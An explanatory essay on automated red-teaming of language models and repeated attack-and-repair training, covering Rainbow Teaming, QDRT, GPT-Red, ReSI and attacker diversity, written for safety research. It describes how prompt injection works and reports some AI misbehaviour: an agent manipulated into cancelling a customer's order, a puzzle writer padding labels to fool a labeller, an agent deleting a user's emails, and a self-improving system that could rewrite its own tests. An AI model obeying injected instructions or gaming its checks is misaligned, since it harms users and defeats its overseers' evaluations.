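The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial prompts that draw an unsafe or wrong response, according to a given judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, it reached about 92% after 2,000 iterations against both Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, which were among the safest publicly available models in 2024. It reached 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

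Two simpler versions of the search did worse against Llama 2-chat 7B. One wrote each prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. This supports the argument for letting solutions move between cells. Samvelyan and colleagues got a similar result in their trivia search, which filled 97% of the archive when it built on stored questions and 90% when it started afresh each time. Building on stored questions also produced harder and more varied questions.

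The search can settle on whatever is easiest to elicit in each category, so a 92% success rate doesn't mean that 92% of harmful requests would succeed. Samvelyan and colleagues also aimed 1,000 prompts at 100 specific behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Llama Guard classified 66 prompts as successful, covering 41 behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier found only 8, covering 7. By both counts, Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR, an existing method.

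The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, of each model's prompts when Samvelyan and colleagues tried them on other models. Llama Guard judged the responses, and only the best of four counted.

| Prompts found using | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
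| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

On average, the prompts kept half their success rate on a new model, though this ranged from 1% to 93%. Prompts generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round.

A higher success rate also came with less variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that discards near copies, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts' wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, the search reused effective prompts in many cells. The categories overlap, so a full archive can still contain a lot of repetition.

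The automatic checks were least reliable in cybersecurity, where the goal was to find prompts that led models to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. An automatic evaluation counted every prompt in the archives as a success against all four models tested. Human experts confirmed 94% of these successes for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B, and 80% for the larger version of each, so the method still worked well by their count.

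### Repairing the model

The archives can also serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives, totaling 1,500 prompts, against Llama 2-chat 7B and set aside three archives for testing. They used a larger Llama 2 model to write safe refusals to the 1,200 prompts in the other 12, then fine-tuned the smaller model on these examples.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
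| Success of the 300 held-out prompts, by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of the same prompts, by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of a new 2,000-iteration search | 92% | 39% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The 0.3% failure rate comes from held-out prompts. The model had not trained on these, but they came from the same kind of search as the training prompts, run against the unrepaired model. The low rate shows that the repair carried over to other failures of the kind already found. The 39% rate comes from the new search, which chose its prompts according to how the repaired model responded, so it could target the remaining weaknesses. This rate shows how the model held up against an attacker that adapted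 to the repair.

Robustness includes how a system handles inputs chosen to make it fail, so 39% is the more relevant figure. It comes from one method run for 2,000 iterations, and a longer or different search might find more failures. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of attack and repair to help, but they reported only one.

The repair had little effect on general ability or helpfulness. However, none of these scores directly measures how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests, a problem that safety measures can cause. In a separate test, adding standing instructions that stressed safety cut the search's success rate against the original model from 92% to 51%, but also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

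### Is the search open-ended?

Samvelyan and colleagues call Rainbow Teaming open-ended and cite the formal definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires both novelty and learnability. Rainbow Teaming is plausibly learnable because each prompt is a rewritten version of an earlier one, so studying the archive's history should help an observer predict the next prompts.

Novelty is harder to establish. People chose the categories in advance, and the search cannot add a risk or style that they left out. Novelty is still possible because the wording within a cell can keep changing. But the definition requires later prompts to become ever harder to predict for an observer who stopped learning at any given point, and the paper doesn't measure this. Its evidence is that the archive kept changing after most of its prompts had succeeded, and a prompt can be more harmful than the one it replaces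 without being harder to predict.

Rainbow Teaming searches a 100-cell archive against a model that doesn't change, so it is probably finitely open-ended at best. The same is true of the AdA agent, whose novelty eventually levelled off. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that later versions could discover categories automatically.

### Later designs

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, kept the fixed categories but changed what the search produces. Instead of evolving individual prompts, their method, QDRT, trains several attacker models that can write new ones on demand. Each attacker specialises in certain attack styles, and the archive stores many prompts per cell. For a prompt $x$ that should fit risk category $c$ and style $s$, an attacker's reward is

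$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\,p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is the tested model's response and $r(x,y)$ is the estimated probability that it is unsafe. The other two terms are the estimated probabilities that the attack fits the requested category and style. With values of 0.9 for unsafe, 0.8 for category and 0.1 for style, the reward is only 0.072, so an attacker gains little from a successful attack of the wrong kind.

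This addresses the problem of unchecked labels in Rainbow Teaming, but it also adds another evaluator that a system can fool. Dharna and colleagues describe such a case in ACES, which uses a MAP-Elites archive to collect programming puzzles that require different skills. In one experiment, the model writing the puzzles added comments that listed skills the code didn't need. The labelling model included these skills in its labels, so the archive seemed varied when most of it was simple, mislabelled code. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller.

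In tests on three models, QDRT filled 96% to 98% of a 154-cell archive, while Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66%. The comparison was uneven, because Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts and QDRT from an improved set. QDRT had also trained on the kind of labels that determined its score. Wang and colleagues then had an independent model relabel the attack styles. QDRT still beat two other methods that train attackers, but this check did not include Rainbow Teaming.

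Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, studied a search that groups prompts by similarity as they appear, rather than using a predefined grid, and uses the groups to decide which prompts to rewrite. They tested four versions, combining two measures of similarity with two rules for forming groups, and ran each ten times.

In all four versions, the highest-scoring prompts became more alike as the search went on. Two versions tied for the highest median score, but one spread its best groups across many topics, while the other usually put almost all its grouped prompts into a single group. The number of groups was therefore a poor guide to either success or variety. Even without the grid, the researchers still had to decide what makes two failures different by choosing a measure of similarity, and that choice strongly affected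 which prompts the search grouped together.

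## Whether repeated attack and repair keeps AI systems robust

After one round of repair with Rainbow Teaming, a new search still succeeded against Llama 2 39% of the time. The larger hope is that repeating the cycle will keep a system robust as both it and its attackers change. That hope depends on four premises:

1. An algorithm can find a model's failures.
2. Training on those failures also repairs failures that the search did not find.
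3. The search keeps finding new failures as the model improves.
4. The judge that decides what counts as a failure stays reliable.

### Finding failures automatically

Rainbow Teaming was one of several automatic methods Meta used to add adversarial prompts to the safety training data for Llama 3, released in 2024. People wrote most of that data, but Meta had found errors and inconsistencies in their work. Meta reported results only for its safety training as a whole, so they don't show how much Rainbow Teaming contributed. The company also kept a team of human experts, who found weaknesses in long conversations and in how the model combined tools.

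OpenAI has since tested a related idea on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that learned to attack other models through self-play, in what they call the largest documented safety training run for a language model. They do not cite Rainbow Teaming, so the similarity does not show that it directly influenced their work.

GPT-Red mainly practises *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. Training repeats these steps:

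1. The system picks a task and one of several defender models.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and control over one part of the material the defender will read.
3. It tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits its best one.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything a real attacker could not control.
5. The defender does the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
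6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the defender has to finish its task, it cannot win simply by refusing to do anything.

On scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks against GPT-5.1 than human contestants or GPT-5.5, the model it was built from. In ten further scenarios involving data theft, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the hard ones. GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

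This is strong evidence that an algorithm can find failures in scenarios people have set up. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

### Whether a repair carries over

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. To test whether the training carried over to unseen attacks, Wallace and colleagues held back the more successful half of a set of attacks, one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best. It also resisted every human-written attack from the competition. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.

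GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker used for the last figure, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. The human attacks are a more independent test, although their writers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6, which did not yet exist. On one difficult category of attack, resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6, but the two models differ in many ways besides this training. A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence that self-play itself helped. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster, and ended up more robust, than those that trained against a fixed one. Wallace and colleagues still write that "robustness remains far from solved".

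A stricter test uses a method of attack that played no part in training. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran repeated rounds of attack and repair on four models. In each round, three automated methods attacked the current model, and an AI research agent tried out ways to train the model on the successful attacks. The researchers then tested the final models with a fourth method, X-Teaming, which adapts its approach over a conversation. They compared the results with those of MAGIC, which trains one attacker and one defender against each other. The table gives X-Teaming's success rates in per cent.

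| Model | Rounds of repair | Before | After ReSI | After MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2 | 80.5 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 100.0 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | 98.7 | 37.7 | 97.5 |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8 | 43.4 | not tested |

On average, the success rate fell from 86% to 31%, so the repairs did extend to an unfamiliar kind of attack. Repairs don't always extend this way, since MAGIC worked as well as ReSI on Qwen but did almost nothing for DeepSeek. ReSI used a training method and data chosen separately for each model, and this tailoring may matter as much as repeating the cycle. The repairs also lowered Ministral's score on a test of graduate-level science from 71% to 66% and made all four models slightly worse at following instructions.

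Zheng and colleagues also tried X-Teaming on four leading models. The best of these, GPT-5.6-Luna, still failed 57% of the time. This is consistent with OpenAI's results, which mostly concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations and on getting models to help with harmful requests, and X-Teaming combines the two. Meta found a similar limit with Llama 3, whose safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, so the company had to collect data for each one. Repairs seem to generalize much more easily to new attacks of a familiar kind than to areas that the training barely covered.

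### Whether the attacks stay varied

An attacker that finds one effective trick has little incentive to look for another. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to attack a smaller Phi-4 model, rewarding the attacker only for success. Tava ran the experiment three times. Each run lasted 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. At each check, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests.

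To measure variety, a separate model converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Tava then calculated $d_b$, the average distance between the prompts written for the same request $b$. The share of the original variety that remains after $u$ updates is

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

In one run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, which means the attacker lost about 35% of its original variety. At the final check, the loss across the three runs was 37% to 39%. Meanwhile, the success rate of the attacker's first prompt for each request rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

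The loss of variety is somewhat smaller than it looks. The attacker's prompts grew longer, and longer prompts tend to score as less varied, so the loss was 28% to 32% after adjusting for length. Tava also ended the experiment early, partly because of the budget, after seeing intermediate results. Stopping this way can make a finding look more certain than it is. The attacker's success rate was still high at the end, although Tava measured it against the original defender, not the one that had been learning. The experiment shows that the attacks became less varied, but not whether this left the defender weaker.

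Ordinary chatbot training can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes a model to people's preferences. In a study Tava cites, by Robert Kirk and others with Raileanu as the last author, this training helped models generalise to new inputs but reduced the variety of their outputs. This tradeoff suits a defender, which has to cope with new inputs, better than it suits an attacker.

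Attacks can stay more varied if the attacker's opponents keep changing. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and penalised the attacker for repeating itself. They then removed the penalty, stopped training the other two models, or did both. Variety is scored from 0 to 1, and the last two columns give attack success rates against a weaker and a stronger model.

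| Attacker's training | Variety | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning opponents and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Learning opponents only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker with neither a learning opponent nor the penalty repeated a few fixed templates. It was the most successful attacker against the weaker model but nearly useless against the stronger one, so a high success rate can hide a lack of variety. Opponents that learned preserved far more variety than the penalty did.

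OpenAI found that the number of opponents matters too. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced nine defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses, and an attack that beat one defender did not always beat the others. MAESTRO relied on a population of opponents for a similar reason. Tava's attacker faced only one defender, which may partly explain why its range of attacks narrowed.

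To keep a model robust, a developer must also be able to repair the failures it finds. Zheng and colleagues accepted a new version of a model only if it was safer than the last one and not much worse than the original at following instructions and answering harmless questions. All four models stopped improving after one to three rounds because no new version met these conditions. X-Teaming could still break all four, so many failures remained when the process ended.

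### Whether the judge stays reliable

A judge's mistakes matter more as the model improves. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. If 400 of 1,000 attacks succeed, it flags 430 responses, and 93% of the flags are correct. If only 10 succeed, it flags about 60, and only a sixth are correct. Most of the repairs would then train the model to avoid safe answers, and the attacker would earn most of its rewards from the judge's errors.

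Training the judge along with the other models is one possible remedy. Tan and colleagues trained judges to distinguish between unsafe responses, plain refusals and safe, helpful answers. During training, the largest judge's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2% and the smallest's from 48.2% to 56.2%. The test included only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, so it probably left out many of the hardest cases. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify a judge's errors from one round to the next.

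OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty by using goals that a program can check, such as whether the defender revealed a secret number, but attackers still found gaps in these checks. In one task, the defender had instructions not to use emojis or symbols, and an attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. A developer can correct a rule like that once someone notices the problem. The premise is much less secure when the goal requires judgement, such as deciding whether advice is harmful.

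### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Some of Raileanu's colleagues want open-ended systems for far more than safety testing. Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI, meaning a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. They reason that people build up knowledge and technology through continual invention, so a system that surpasses people must be able to do the same.

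The definition of superhuman AI does not require it to be open-ended. A system could outperform everyone on a wide but fixed range of tasks and then never produce anything new. And if its discoveries became too complex for people to learn from, it would stop being open-ended to human observers without becoming less capable. Hughes and colleagues recognise this second possibility and see it as a reason to build systems that help people keep up. That is a good reason to want superhuman AI to be open-ended, but it does not make open-endedness essential.

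They also argue that training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce open-endedness. Discovery depends on forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results, and written records seldom capture the whole process. They concede that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, since any finished system will have learned from some total body of data, but they claim that nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance. Even if they are right, a model might get enough experience from a large but finite set of tasks.

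The last part of the argument is that language models have what earlier open-ended systems lacked, namely a learned sense of what people find interesting and the ability to produce sensible variations on an idea in almost any field. But when a model judges what is interesting, a search can find results that fool it, as happened with the classifier in Rainbow Teaming. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that such models may favour results that are new but uninformative or misleading.

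### Testing a system that is meant to surprise

Because an open-ended system must keep producing novelty, Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify it once and then rely on the result. They write $R_t(A)$ for the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from an artefact $A$, and $\epsilon$ for the most harm that is acceptable. Certification fails if, for two artefacts that the system produces after time $t$,

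$$R_t(A_{\text{earlier}}) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_{\text{later}})$$

so that one artefact seems safe and a later one does not. As written, both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so the formula covers a danger that the observer can already foresee. The harder case is a danger that the observer underestimates.

Surprises can also be harmless, as AlphaGo's unexpected moves were. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their parallel claim about misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. In one of their real cases, an agent deleted a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. The agent was carrying out a task, not searching for novelty, so the case shows a danger of long-running agents in general.

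Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give a better reason to expect trouble. In ordinary training, the reward is usually close to what the designer wants, such as accuracy for a classifier. In an open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about what will eventually lead to good results, and the agents that emerge may develop goals of their own. For example, evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues add that much of what people value comes from departing from evolution's incentives, so designers may not want to rule out such departures entirely. They leave open whether the results of open-ended search have regularities that would make them easier to control.

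Hughes and colleagues accept much of this and reply that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together. They argue that if some failures can't be foreseen, society needs safety measures that adapt and become stronger after each failure. This is attack and repair on a much larger scale, and it depends on the same premises. It also assumes that people will notice and survive each failure. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives a bad answer in a test, but much less so for a system that could help design a dangerous virus.

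Sheth and colleagues call the use of open-ended methods for robustness "an important positive case", but say it does not remove the need for safety analysis. Their objection applies less to Rainbow Teaming and GPT-Red than to open-ended systems in general use. In both methods, the surprises come from an attacker that developers can keep in a controlled setting, and the model that people use stops changing before release.

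### From finding failures to making discoveries

Air Street Press reports that Raileanu is building an Open-Ended Discovery group at Google DeepMind to find new knowledge, capabilities or algorithms "in a self-improving loop". She previously worked at Meta on MLGym, a 2025 benchmark that tests AI agents on machine learning research. The agents implement methods, run experiments, analyse the results and try again.

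ReSI shows how this kind of agent can contribute to safety. GPT-4o, by then an old model, guided the choice and refinement of training methods for the four models. It could not change the search procedure or the tests used to decide whether a new version was acceptable. A system that improves itself, which Rocktäschel's start-up Recursive Superintelligence also aims to build, would need an equally independent check. If it could rewrite its own tests, it could pass them without becoming safer.

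The gains in GPT-5.6 and the ReSI models came from periodic retraining, so the researchers could attack a finished version before anyone relied on it. Air Street Press argues that a model which cannot keep learning "becomes a periodic retraining job with brittle edges". But if a model kept learning after release, its developers would have to keep testing it for as long as people used it.
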